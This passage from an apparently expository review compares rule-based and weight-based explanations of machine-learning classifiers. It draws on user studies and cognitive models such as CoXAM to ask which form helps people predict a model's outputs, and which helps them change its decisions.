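When the tree was hidden, they tried to do the same from memory, recalling the top attribute and its threshold, then the next, and so on. One student used a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72, and another sometimes forgot which attribute came next. In the wine tree, a reader who mixed up the two taint limits would compare bottle C with 0.6 and wrongly call it high.

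The students may not have developed their sense of how strongly each attribute affects the decision entirely on their own, because they read the same weights tutorial as the later online participants, including its hint to focus on the attributes that usually contribute most. Rawshan and colleagues don't say how many students used each strategy.

### A simulated memory

Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer model of a person who reads, remembers and applies the two forms. Its memory comes from ACT-R, a general theory of thinking that Anderson, Bothell and colleagues set out in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*. Memory in this theory consists of small items, and each has an activation:

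activation = ln(sum over past uses of 1 / √time since that use) − mismatches + random noise

When the simulated reader looks for something, the item with the highest activation comes to mind if its activation is above a threshold. Mismatches are details in which an item differs from what the reader is looking for.

If we leave out the noise and measure time in seconds, an item that the reader used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.3. If the reader also used it 25 seconds ago, the activation is −1.2. With a threshold of −2, the reader would have forgotten the item in the first case but not in the second. *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory* explains that such formulas are based on the idea that people are more likely to need information again if they have met it often and recently.

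A tree takes up more of this memory than a list of weights. Each weight is one item, such as "alcohol, 2". For a tree, the reader has to store four items for each comparison (the attribute, the threshold and where each of the two branches leads) and one for each leaf (the prediction). The wine tree has three comparisons and four leaves, so it needs 16 items. The wine formula needs three, for its two weights and a constant.

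Classifying one bottle from memory takes seven of the tree's 16 items: an attribute, a threshold and a branch for each of two comparisons, and a leaf. If the reader has a 90% chance of recalling any one item, the chance of recalling all seven is 48%, compared with 73% for the three numbers in the formula. Forgetting an item also matters more with the tree. A reader who forgets the first threshold doesn't know which branch to take, while one who forgets the formula's weight for taint can still go by alcohol.

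The activation formula also allows mix-ups like the one between 0.56 and 0.72. When the simulated reader tries to recall the taint limit for weak wines, the limit for strong wines loses only one point of activation because it differs only in its place in the tree. It will still come to mind first if its past uses add up to more than about 2.7 times the total for the weak-wine limit.

This plausibly explains why people did so much worse when Rawshan and colleagues hid the tree. But the researchers chose how many items a tree needs, and *Ignore Similarity If You Can* describes another model built on ACT-R that stores a whole classification rule as a single item. People might remember the wine tree that way too, as a sentence like "under 0.6 if it's strong, under 0.3 if it's weak". A tree stored as one item would be easier to recall than three separate numbers.

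### From evidence to an answer

Once the simulated reader has what it needs, the chosen strategy produces a number for how strong the evidence is. For a rough calculation, this is

evidence = size of the total / sum of the sizes of the contributions

A 14% wine with a taint of 0.2 scores 28 − 4 − 14 = 10. If the constant counts as a contribution, the evidence is 10 / 46, or 0.22. For bottle A, it is 2 / 46, or 0.04, because the contributions almost cancel. The feel for pull uses the same ratio with the reader's own impressions in place of the weights.

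For a tree, the evidence is the sum of the distances between each value and its threshold along the path. If the attributes are not rescaled, the evidence is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for bottle A and 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 for bottle C, so the simulated reader is slower and less reliable on bottle C. Adding the distances is questionable because a clear first comparison then makes up for a very close second one. A real reader who misjudges the second comparison gets the wrong answer, however clear the first one was.

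CoXAM converts evidence into an answer with a drift-diffusion model, a standard tool in psychology. The idea is that evidence builds up unevenly over time until there is enough for a decision. Demanding more evidence takes more effort but prevents mistakes:

probability of the favoured answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × effort × evidence / noise²))

expected time = (effort / evidence) × tanh(effort × evidence / noise²)

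Here the function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. With evidence of 0.5 and noise of 1, an effort of 1 gives the favoured answer 73% of the time and takes 0.9 units of time. Doubling the effort raises the probability to 88% but more than triples the time, to 3.0 units.

The program adds one second for each item the reader has to read and two seconds for each explicit calculation, which is close to the 2.2 seconds that Bettman and colleagues estimated for a multiplication. It also answers at random 5% of the time, to allow for slips.

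### Choosing a strategy

CoXAM gives each strategy a value:

value = probability of a correct answer − cost per second × time

The penalty for each second spent deciding differs between people. It is higher for someone in a hurry, who will accept a less accurate strategy if it is faster. A small neural network, called the controller, chooses the strategy, the effort and which attributes to consider. Rawshan and colleagues trained the controller by trial and error on four other datasets, rewarding it with the value of each choice, so that it would start with some experience, as a person would.

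A simulated reader who relies on a sense of each attribute's pull starts with a pull of +1 or −1 for each attribute, depending on the sign of its weight, and adjusts it after each of the network's predictions. Suppose a wine has a rescaled alcohol value of 1, and the reader thinks it has a 70% chance of being high quality. If the network classifies it as low quality, the reader lowers the pull of alcohol from 1 to about 0.4.

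Here, the reader takes only the direction of each attribute's effect from the explanation, ignores the size of the weights, and learns the rest from feedback.

### Which strategies worked

Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to the participants in their main experiment, then calculated how accurate simulated readers were with each strategy and how long they took.

| Data | Strategy | Explanation shown | Explanation hidden |
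| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | Following the tree | 72.1% (8.7 s) | 65.5% (8.3 s) |
| Wine | Rough calculation | 48.6% (11.4 s) | 49.1% (9.4 s) |
| Wine | Feel for pull | 75.5% (11.2 s) | 73.5% (11.0 s) |
| Mushrooms | Following the tree | 74.6% (9.2 s) | 63.2% (8.9 s) |
| Mushrooms | Rough calculation | 64.6% (11.0 s) | 60.9% (10.7 s) |
| Mushrooms | Feel for pull | 49.4% (11.2 s) | 56.1% (12.3 s) |

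With weights, the feel for pull did far better than rough calculation on wine but worse on mushrooms, and the controller chose the better strategy for each dataset. Following the tree was the fastest strategy on both datasets, but it lost 7 points on wine and 11 on mushrooms when the tree was hidden. The feel for pull lost only 2 points on wine, and it was less affected than the other strategies when the simulated readers were made more forgetful.

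The figures for rough calculation on wine are hard to believe. Anyone who multiplied and added correctly would have scored 90%, and even a careless estimate should do better than chance. The standard error is about 6 points, compared with 2 for the feel for pull, probably because the controller rarely selected calculation on wine. The low score for the feel for pull on mushrooms has the same problem.

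Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the larger numbers for wine, but large numbers are no harder in their equations. Multiplying all the contributions by ten leaves the evidence unchanged, and a calculation takes two seconds regardless of how many digits it has.

A more likely cause within the model is that large amounts cancel out. In the made-up wine formula, alcohol adds between 18.6 and 24 points to every wine on the participants' scale, and the constant and the taint subtract most of those points. The total is small compared with the amounts that produced it, so it counts as weak evidence. If this also happens with the real weights, designers could reduce it without changing any predictions by measuring alcohol from 9% instead of from zero and adjusting the constant to match.

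The times depend heavily on how long reading and calculating are assumed to take, and Rawshan and colleagues say they weren't trying to match real response times closely. Oddly, the feel for pull, which is supposed to be a shortcut, takes about as long as the calculation it replaces.

Some of the model's choices still depend on time. The mixed group saw both forms of explanation, and its simulated readers mostly followed the tree, even on wine. There, with the explanation shown, the feel for pull was 3.4 points more accurate but took 2.5 seconds longer. A reader would therefore prefer the tree if saving a second were worth more than about 1.4 points of accuracy.

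### How well the model fits

Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to each participant's 40 forward predictions by adjusting the memory threshold, the penalty for time spent and the amount of noise. They then compared the average accuracy of simulated and real readers in 12 conditions, one for each combination of the two datasets, the three groups, and explanations shown or hidden. The correlation was 0.91, and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points.

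*Rules or Weights* compares the model with the same answers used to fit it, so a close match is not surprising. Changing the noise alone can raise or lower a simulated person's accuracy. The model also reproduces the effect of hiding the explanation, which is stronger evidence for it because the same three numbers had to work for both kinds of trial. A stricter test would be to fit the model to half of a person's answers and predict the other half.

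They also compared CoXAM with simpler models, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A lower BIC is better. A model's BIC falls when the model makes people's actual answers more probable, and each adjustable number in the model raises it. One simpler model applied the tree or formula the participant had seen, with an adjustable amount of random error. A model that treated all 40 answers as coin tosses would have a BIC of 55.5.

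| Data and form | CoXAM | Tree or formula with random error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wine, rules | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| Wine, weights | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| Mushrooms, rules | 52.5 | 47.1 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 54.1 | 77.7 |

CoXAM, which models memory and strategies, assigns slightly higher probability to the answers of people who used rules on mushrooms, but the improvement is too small to justify its two extra parameters. Allowing for those parameters, a simpler model that assumes people follow the decision tree and sometimes make mistakes describes them at least as well.

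For weights on the mushroom data, CoXAM does much better than its rival, but only because the rival does so badly. CoXAM itself is barely better than a coin toss there, and the rival is much worse than one. A model that can add random error should never do much worse than a coin toss, because with enough error it would match one, so Rawshan and colleagues presumably limited how much error the rival could add.

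The model is also much better at predicting groups than individuals. On a typical trial, it assigned the person's answer a probability of about 58% to 62%, depending on the data and the form, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

CoXAM's fit is too loose to establish which strategies people used, and nobody asked the 340 participants how they reached their answers. Rawshan and colleagues trained the model's controller to prefer accurate and fast strategies. Their claim that participants could flexibly identify the more successful strategy describes what this controller did. Real participants may have chosen differently or used a strategy that isn't in the model.

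### What people remember of the weights

People did about as well on the wine task with the weights hidden as with them visible. They may have remembered only which way each feature moved the prediction, rather than the weights themselves. Dawes's results with crude weights suggest that this could be enough.

An earlier experiment by the same group indicates that people don't remember the weights well. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) had 160 people predict a model's house prices from four attributes, such as living area and number of bathrooms. For each of 30 houses, participants guessed the price without the weights, then saw the weights and guessed again. At the end, they entered the weights and the constant from memory for a small bonus.

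Some participants saw one global list of weights for all houses, and others saw local weights that changed from house to house. A third group saw what Bo and colleagues call incremental weights. These participants got one list for houses under 2,500 square feet, and for larger houses they saw how much to add to each weight. (A fourth group saw two separate lists, one for each size of house.)

People who saw incremental weights recalled the constant more accurately than those who saw global or local weights, with an average error $456,000 smaller. The constant in the global list was about −$1.04 million. Recall of most other weights did not differ significantly between the groups.

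Bo and colleagues expected people to recall the global list best because it had the fewest numbers, but they didn't. This is a problem for any explanation of memory based only on the number of items, including the one in CoXAM. People may have tried harder to learn the incremental weights because these matched the model's prices more closely, or comparing the two lists may have helped them remember.

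These participants had also shown some ability to use weights by passing screening questions that another 336 people failed. The general public would probably not remember the numbers better.

If people do remember only the direction of each weight, "weights are easier to remember" is a misleading summary of the wine result. A short sentence, such as "alcohol counts for a wine and vinegar taint counts against it", might have worked just as well as the table.

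### Bars with and without directions

The companion study that used local weights gives more evidence about directions. Rawshan and colleagues first had 20 students think aloud while using two of the study's three displays, which showed no explanation, bars without directions, or bars with directions.

Students who got no explanation picked a few attributes that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. When the bars showed directions, every student added up the bars for and against, usually looking only at the longest ones. One just checked which colour there was more of. This supports the idea that people treat weights as a rough balance of pros and cons.

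Bars without directions led to more varied reasoning. Some students worked out the missing directions from earlier cases and then added up the bars. Others looked for a past case with similar values for the attributes that had the longest bars. A few ignored the values and looked for patterns in the bars. One of them, for example, answered "type 1" whenever taint was more important than alcohol. This method is unreliable because an attribute can be important for either answer.

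Xuan and colleagues had found that people guess at directions when a chart leaves them out. In the online experiment, leaving them out also made people worse at predicting the model. On wine, people who saw bars without directions scored 65.4%, 18 points lower than those who saw directions. On forest cover, they scored 61.7%, 33 points lower. On income, the gap was only 6 points and could be due to chance.

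To infer the strategies of the 335 online participants, the researchers built CoAX, a model that stores past cases instead of weights. It chooses an answer for a new wine by a vote among earlier wines, with recent and similar ones counting more. CoXAM has no such strategy for forward simulation, although a person who can't see the weights might well think, "the last wine like this was Type 2."

According to CoAX, when the bars were hidden, only 32% to 65% of people who had trained with directions still added up pushes for and against, depending on the dataset. The rest compared cases on a few attributes, like people who had never seen an explanation. Among people looking at bars without directions, 22% to 35% seemed to ignore the explanation. About 14% of all participants seemed to be guessing.

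These percentages are less certain than the students' own accounts. For each set of 18 answers, the researchers chose the strategy with the lowest BIC, and guessing was one of the options. Guessing has a BIC of 25.0, so the average of the lowest scores shouldn't be higher than that, but the published averages are between 25.7 and 26.0. Some of these figures are presumably wrong. If they are right, CoAX also scored worse than two ordinary machine-learning models for people who trained with directions.

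CoXAM and CoAX both leave out the first step of reading an explanation, making sense of what is on the screen. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a model that starts with how clearly people can see the parts of a display. They tested it on 455 people by changing the colours of heatmaps, so it has yet to be tried on a tree or a table of weights.

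## Whether size and layout matter more than form

If people do better with a two-question tree than with a list of eight weights, the reason may be that the tree is shorter. If the tree is shown as a flowchart and the weights as a worksheet to fill in, the difference may be due to layout. Size is hard to rule out as the cause because researchers have no agreed way to tell when a tree and a list of weights are equally large.

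### No exchange rate between depth and weights

*Interpretability With Accurate Small Models* points out that size has no standard definition across kinds of model, or even within one kind. The size of a tree may mean its depth or its number of leaves, while the size of a linear model usually means the number of attributes with nonzero weights. Nobody has established how many weights are equivalent to one level of depth.

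The wine tree and the wine formula can come out equal or very unequal, depending on what one counts:

| What one counts | Wine tree | Wine formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes used | 2 | 2 |
| Numbers on display | 3 thresholds | 2 weights and a constant |
| Steps to classify one bottle | 2 comparisons | 2 multiplications, 2 subtractions |
| Items to remember, according to CoXAM | 16 | 3 |

*On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) measures size by the number of attributes, which works for trees, rules and weights alike. But a tree that compared alcohol and taint with fifty different thresholds would still have a size of two. For linear models, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) considers both the number of weights and how large they are. By that measure, multiplying the whole wine formula by ten makes it more complex, although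 every bottle stays in the same class. Slack's count of computer operations also applies to both rules and weights, but it treats multiplying numbers as no harder than glancing at them.

The same rule can be larger or smaller depending on how it is written. One of the loan-default rules that Lumadjeng and colleagues produced flags a loan when at least six of seven conditions hold. The rule fits in one sentence, but an equivalent decision tree needs 27 comparisons and 28 leaves. A person checking one loan does the same work with either version, going through the conditions until two have failed or six have held.

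Rawshan and colleagues had to use their judgement to match tree sizes with numbers of weights. They paired two-level trees with three weights and three-level trees with six. Size made no significant difference in their results, but they tested only a narrow range.

### Two weights or eight

A much larger set of experiments varied the number of weights while keeping the predictions the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 laypeople in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants had a linear regression model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments, and the rest had no model. Everyone saw the same eight attributes of each apartment. The model used either all eight or only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and its weights were either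 visible or hidden. The two-attribute and eight-attribute models gave the same rounded prices for the ten ordinary test apartments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 per group. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw two weights came closest, and those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. A second experiment with 750 people cut the prices to a tenth, to match typical US homes, and the pattern was the same.

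People without weights presumably guessed from the practice prices, while people with eight weights tried to use them all and got confused. But the number of weights may not be the only reason. In the larger model, the total number of rooms had a negative weight to correct for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and a reader could easily take that for a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also hadn't planned the comparison in which the eight-weight group did worst, although it gave the same result twice.

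This is a serious problem for anyone comparing forms, because a researcher can make weights look helpful or harmful just by choosing how many to show. A tree that does better than eight weights might do worse than two. The result doesn't directly contradict the wine and mushroom experiment, which found no effect of size but used much smaller groups and required only a yes-or-no answer.

Showing people a model's weights can make them correct its mistakes less, even when there are only two weights. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. Everyone could see the odd layout, but people who also saw the weights corrected the price less than people who didn't. Whether the model had two or eight attributes made no strong difference.

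The effect disappeared in a third experiment, in which about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. It came back in a fourth, with 800 people and only the two-attribute model. Some participants there were also told, in a red message, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, visible weights made no significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers drew attention away from the apartment. If so, one line of text was enough to undo the harm, which suggests designers can fix this problem without changing the form. Nobody in these experiments saw a tree, so it is unclear whether thresholds would distract people as much.

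### What slows a reader of rules

For rules, the most detailed evidence on size comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, by Lage, Chen and colleagues. They wrote lists of if-then rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat, or which medicines they need, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions. Well over half had a university degree.

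Participants worked out the recommendation for an alien, checked a suggested one, or judged whether changing one fact would affect the suggestion's correctness. The rules varied in several ways, and the table gives the average extra time people who answered correctly took for each addition to the rules.

| Addition | Recipes | Medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
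| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

An intermediate concept is a set of conditions that the rules use as a unit. For example, the wine rules could define a "robust wine" and then refer to robust wines. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only intermediate concepts had a clear effect in both versions. Repetition had no clear effect in either. Length had a clear effect in only one version, which was the medicine version according to the published figures but the recipe version according to the accompanying text.

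Lengthening an explanation from two lines to ten slowed people about as much as adding one or two concepts. Giving a concept a name and a line of its own, which looks tidier, made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than leaving the conditions inside the rules. Response time also depended heavily on the question. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a change than to work out a recommendation, which is more time than eight extra lines added.

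None of these additions clearly lowered accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so participants probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower. A person who skims a refusal letter may therefore make more mistakes when the explanation is long.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people, some of them data-mining experts, 98 questions about trees with different shapes. How far down the tree a person had to go to answer mattered most, ahead of the number of leaves and the number of branches at each split. This agrees with Slack's finding about long paths.

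Adding leaves to one side of a decision tree doesn't affect readers whose cases fall on the other side, but adding a weight affects every reader.

### The same rules in another layout

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared four displays of credit-scoring models in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. The participants were business students who had not used any of the displays before, which makes them closer to lay users than most students in this field.

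The four displays were a decision table, a tree, a list of written rules, and a list of "oblique" rules, which contain weighted sums. A decision table is a grid in which every case fits exactly one column. The wine tree would become a table with four columns, one per leaf, and rows for alcohol, taint and the prediction. The wine formula becomes an oblique rule when written as "if 2 × alcohol − 20 × vinegar taint is over 14, quality is high".

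The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other displays, and found tables easiest to use.

Tables may have outperformed oblique rules because oblique rules require arithmetic. But arithmetic can't explain why tables also outperformed trees and written rules, since all three only compare values with thresholds. Layout therefore made a measurable difference within rules, and an experimenter who uses a tree to represent rules may be underrating them.

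Tables don't always work best, though. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* compared tables of rules, trees, three-dimensional graphs and regression weights as displays in DEX, a program that supports decisions with stored expert knowledge. People rated the trees clearly best for understandability and clarity. The two studies used different kinds of table, and one relied partly on ratings, so they may not conflict. But they make it hard to name one best layout for rules.

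Smaller details of layout can matter as well. In their pilot studies, Lage and colleagues tried presenting the rules as a list or as paragraphs, putting the condition before or after the conclusion, colouring the text, and moving the boxes. All of these changes affected speed and accuracy, and they kept the most accurate version for the main experiments. They gave no figures for the pilots, so one can't compare the effects properly. Still, rearranging the screen changed how often people were right, whereas going from two rules to ten had no clear effect.

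### Whether people want short explanations

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, question the assumption that people prefer shorter rules. They separate how well someone can apply a rule from its plausibility, or how likely a user is to accept it as an explanation. They collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people on rules from four domains and found no sign of a preference for shorter rules. In two of the domains, people somewhat preferred longer ones.

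The researchers connect this with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that covers it. "At least 11% alcohol and a taint under 0.6" can't describe more wines than "at least 11% alcohol", but people may take the extra detail as further evidence.

Kliegr argues in his doctoral thesis that rule-based models should be more concise, partly to limit such biases. His method for trimming rules removed an average of 53% of the conditions across 22 datasets, and the models stayed about as accurate.

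People's preference for detail affects comparisons between forms, because they may vote for an explanation or rate it highly because it is long, even though the length slows them down when they use it. This preference is not evidence that they understand long rules better.

### Points instead of weights

Scoring systems belong somewhere between rules and weights. They turn each attribute into a yes-or-no condition, as a rule does, and then add up points, as a formula does. Lumadjeng and colleagues give an example for predicting whether someone will default on a credit card:

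- The person uses a large share of their credit: 5 points
- The person has been in work for a short time: 3 points
- The person is young: 1 point

The card flags anyone with at least 6 points. An older applicant who uses most of their credit and has just started work gets 5 + 3 = 8 points and is flagged. A young applicant who has just started work but uses little credit gets 3 + 1 = 4 points and is not flagged.

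The card has so few conditions that it can also be written as a short rule: "flag people who use a lot of their credit and are either young or new to work". The rule shows that youth and short employment are interchangeable, which is hard to see from the points because short employment earns three times as many. Either one is enough to push a heavy credit user over the limit, and neither changes the decision for anyone else.

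A simpler version, called a tally, gives every condition one point. The wine tree can be written as a tally. It rates a wine as high quality exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: the alcohol is at least 11%, the taint is under 0.6, and the taint is under 0.3. Bottle C, with 10.9% alcohol and a taint of 0.31, meets only the second, so it is rated low. People who saw the tally and people who saw the tree would have the same model, with the same fidelity and thresholds, so any difference in their scores would be due to the layout.

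The August 2026 finance study by Lumadjeng and colleagues came close to such a comparison, since all four forms it tested used the same attributes, seven for loan defaults and four for fraud. With each form, 92–100% of answers about the effect of a stated condition were correct. Equal size may have helped to produce similar scores, but the question was so easy that it could hardly have revealed a difference.

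The respondents' preferences did differ. The comparison covered 14 people who worked in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers, leaving out the two of the 36 respondents who belonged to neither group. Each person chose a form for practical use for each of the two datasets.

| Preferred form | Finance and risk (14 people) | AI researchers (20 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
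| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Equation | 14% | 10% |

The participants were a small group of professionals, and the 57% is 16 of 28 choices. The point-based row also combines two of the four options, so people choosing at random would have picked one of those two half the time.

The finance group may have liked having a sentence in plain English, so its choice should not count as support for rules. The directional rule for loans begins "Predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low", and continues through five more attributes. It states no thresholds and gives no prediction for cases where only some of the conditions hold. The scorecard and the tally do use thresholds, though the display describes them only as "high" or "low". To use the directional rule as a classifier, the researchers multiplied the scaled values of the attributes that should be high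 and divided by those that should be low, so each attribute had the same exponent. This makes it similar to Dawes's equal weights, although it is worded as a rule.

The directional rule also kept more of the original model's ability to pick out defaulters. It scored 0.642 on this measure, compared with 0.885 for the equation with about seven attributes and 0.329 for the scorecard. Respondents didn't know this when they chose.

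### Curves instead of weights

Another way to extend weights is to replace some of them with curves. In a generalised additive model, each attribute has a curve that shows how much each value adds to the score, and the reader sums these amounts. This solves the problem of the mushroom caps, because a curve can be high for medium-sized caps and low for small and large ones. However, a curve is harder to take in than a number.

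Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure that price by counting the pieces into which a reader's eye divides a chart. A curve has one piece more than it has turning points, so a cap-size curve with a single peak has two. The mental load of the whole explanation is proportional to

pieces of curve + α × straight lines + β × weights

where the weights appear as dots on a shared chart. The researchers estimated α and β from the time people needed to read and memorise each kind of display. Their program then smooths curves, straightens them into weights, or removes them, until the load is as low as the designer wants.

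In a study with 398 users, Abdul and colleagues found that such mixtures could lower the load without making the explanation less accurate, or make it more accurate without raising the load. They argue that one curve can be more meaningful and easier to remember than several weights. If they are right, an explanation with fewer attributes isn't necessarily the simpler one, even when both explanations are sums.

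The shape of a curve seems to affect how hard it looks. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), which had 57 participants, the number of kinks in a curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in how demanding people rated it. But a curve that looks demanding may still be easy to read at a single value.

Abdul's formula gives the number of weights equivalent to a curve, based on how long people need to read each. It doesn't cover trees, so an experimenter can't use it to decide how many weights to compare with a three-level tree.

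### How far size and layout explain the conflicting results

Layout could explain a good part of the tree's advantage over the worksheet in Slack's experiment, and some of LIME's lead over Anchors in Kaufman's study, where LIME's coloured bars showed the answer to the question that counted most.

Size is a less convincing explanation for the tree's lead on the mushroom data, because showing people three weights instead of six made no significant difference. The 2018 and 2020 experiments with LIME and Anchors treated "I don't know" differently, which is enough to explain why they seemed to disagree, without size or layout.

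One difference between the forms is hard to attribute to size or layout. In Rawshan's main experiment, hiding the explanation hurt people who had used a tree but made no significant difference to people who had used weights. Each group's explanation had kept the same size and layout until it was hidden. Size could still play a part, but the tree's size depends on the task because of its form. The tree is arguably larger than the weights for someone who has to memorise it, as CoXAM's counts of 16 items for the tree and three for the weights imply, but it is smaller for someone who only has to read one path.

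## Acting on a model's decision

A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again can learn this from a good explanation of the model, because the answer depends on how the model works. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. That decision depends on the applicant, so even a perfect explanation of the model may not be enough to make it.

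### What would earn bottle B a high rating

Rules have the obvious advantage for an applicant of stating where the prediction changes, and Rawshan and colleagues call weights "not actionable" by comparison.

Bottle B has 10% alcohol and a vinegar taint of 0.4 g/L, and both the wine tree and the wine formula put it in the low class. A winemaker can see from the tree two ways to move it out of that class. Raising its alcohol to 11% moves it to the branch with the higher taint limit of 0.6 g/L, which it meets. Lowering its taint to just under 0.3 g/L would also change the result.

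With the weights, the winemaker starts from a score of −2, which needs to rise by just over 2. Each percentage point of alcohol adds 2, so raising alcohol by just over 1 point would be enough. Each gram per litre of taint subtracts 20, so lowering taint by just over 0.1 g/L would also be enough. The targets are the same as in the tree, 11% and 0.3 g/L, but finding them takes two divisions.

"Not actionable" is therefore too strong for a reader who can do the division. Crossing one threshold in a tree doesn't always change the decision, either. A wine with 10% alcohol and a taint of 0.7 stays in the low class when its alcohol reaches 11%, because 0.7 is over the taint limit on that branch too. The only single change that works is lowering taint below 0.3, and the winemaker has to follow the new path to its end to find this out.

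### Four ways to find a change

In the think-aloud study by Rawshan and colleagues, the 24 students also tried to reverse the network's predictions by changing one attribute as little as possible. CoXAM includes four strategies for this task, based on what the students said.

Some students worked backwards from the total, as in the example with bottle B. They picked the attribute with the largest weight and divided the total's distance from zero by that weight to find how much the attribute had to change. When the weights were hidden, students couldn't work out a sensible change.

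Changing the attribute with the largest weight may not reverse the prediction, because a weight's size depends on the attribute's units. CoXAM chooses attributes with a probability proportional to their weights, so with the wine formula it would choose taint 91% of the time. But lowering bottle B's taint to 0.31 g/L, the lowest value on the participants' scale, leaves its score at −0.2, still in the low class, while there is plenty of room to raise its alcohol. One student had the opposite problem, moving alcohol to its minimum but finding its weight too small to reverse the prediction.

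Other students relied on their sense of how each attribute influenced the model's decision, and changed one attribute until they thought the decision would change. One of them always changed a mushroom's width, remembering it as "a big positive factor". Students could do this just as well with the weights hidden.

With the tree, students moved an attribute's value across a threshold. Some always used the top question, which is easy to remember, but this change sends the case down a different branch, where the answer may be the same. Others followed the path to the last question and crossed the threshold there. This is usually more reliable because the neighbouring leaf tends to hold the opposite answer. CoXAM models both as one strategy and adjusts how far down the tree each person tends to make the change.

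Students using either form of explanation sometimes repeated an earlier change, such as raising the alcohol. This takes almost no thought, but the change that works for bottle B fails for the wine with a taint of 0.7.

### Weights did better on wine

The 340 online participants in the main experiment did the same task after their 40 forward predictions. In another 40 cases, they saw the network's prediction and used a slider to change one attribute "just enough" to reverse it. They were instructed to make large changes only if necessary. They could see the explanation in half the cases, and they never learned whether a change had worked.

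The results do not support the idea that rules are more actionable than weights. On wine, the rules group reversed the network's prediction in 26.8% of cases, compared with 43.6% for the weights group (p < .001). On mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Both wine scores are lower than the scores for forward simulation. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of reasoning backwards. But the percentages aren't comparable, because a person who guesses gets half the forward predictions right, while moving a random slider a little usually doesn't change the model's decision.

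CoXAM offers a reason for the poor result with rules. Its simulated readers made changes with the explanation in view, and the table shows how often those changes reversed the surrogate's prediction and how often they reversed the network's.

| Data | Strategy | Reversed the surrogate | Reversed the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | Crossing a threshold | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Wine | Working backwards from the total | 57.0% | 47.3% |
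| Wine | Going by feel | 55.8% | 50.3% |
| Wine | Repeating an earlier change | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Mushrooms | Crossing a threshold | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| Mushrooms | Working backwards from the total | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Mushrooms | Going by feel | 71.4% | 44.9% |
| Mushrooms | Repeating an earlier change | 43.0% | 32.7% |

On wine, crossing a threshold was the most successful strategy when changes were tested on the surrogate. When they were tested on the network, its success rate was 28 points lower, while the rates for the two weight strategies were only 10 and 6 points lower. So the simulated readers of the tree often found changes that worked on the tree, but many of those changes didn't work on the network. On mushrooms, the success rates for both forms of explanation fell by 20 to 27 points, which is consistent with the lack of a clear winner there.

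Both surrogates had a fidelity of 90% on the original cases. But a person who makes the smallest possible change moves the case right up to the surrogate's border between the classes, where the surrogate and the network are especially likely to disagree.

Suppose the network behaves exactly like the wine formula, and the winemaker gets the wine tree as its explanation. A wine has 9.5% alcohol and a taint of 0.55. According to the tree, raising the alcohol to 11% would be enough, since the taint is under 0.6. But at 11% the formula still gives a score of −3, and the wine would need just over 12.5% alcohol. A winemaker who followed the explanation correctly would therefore pay to raise the alcohol without changing the network's decision.

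This could easily happen with the real data if the network's border on red wine is close to a slanted line, as the results of Cortez and colleagues suggest. A small tree's stepped border meets a slanted line in only a few places, while the border of a weighted sum can run alongside it. That is stronger evidence for matching the form of explanation to the data than the forward predictions gave, although the reason has little to do with how people think, since a computer that followed the tree would have failed too.

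### Stopping just past the threshold

Participants were told to change each attribute "just enough", so an inexact threshold was especially likely to make them fail. Participants with rules made smaller changes than the others, probably because they remembered the thresholds and stopped just past them. In CoXAM, simulated readers who went further past the decision boundary succeeded more often, whatever their strategy.

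An applicant who can overshoot a threshold may therefore benefit more from a tree than the participants did. But overshooting can be expensive, for example if it means paying off more debt than necessary. A lender can avoid the problem by running the altered application through the real model before recommending a change. If the model is a decision tree, the thresholds are exact and the argument for rules holds.

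The rules group may also have done badly because its members repeated earlier changes, which is how CoXAM explains about 43% of the group's cases. If the simulated readers had crossed a threshold every time instead, their success rate on wine with the tree in view would have risen from about 28% to 33%, still well below the weights group's 43.6%.

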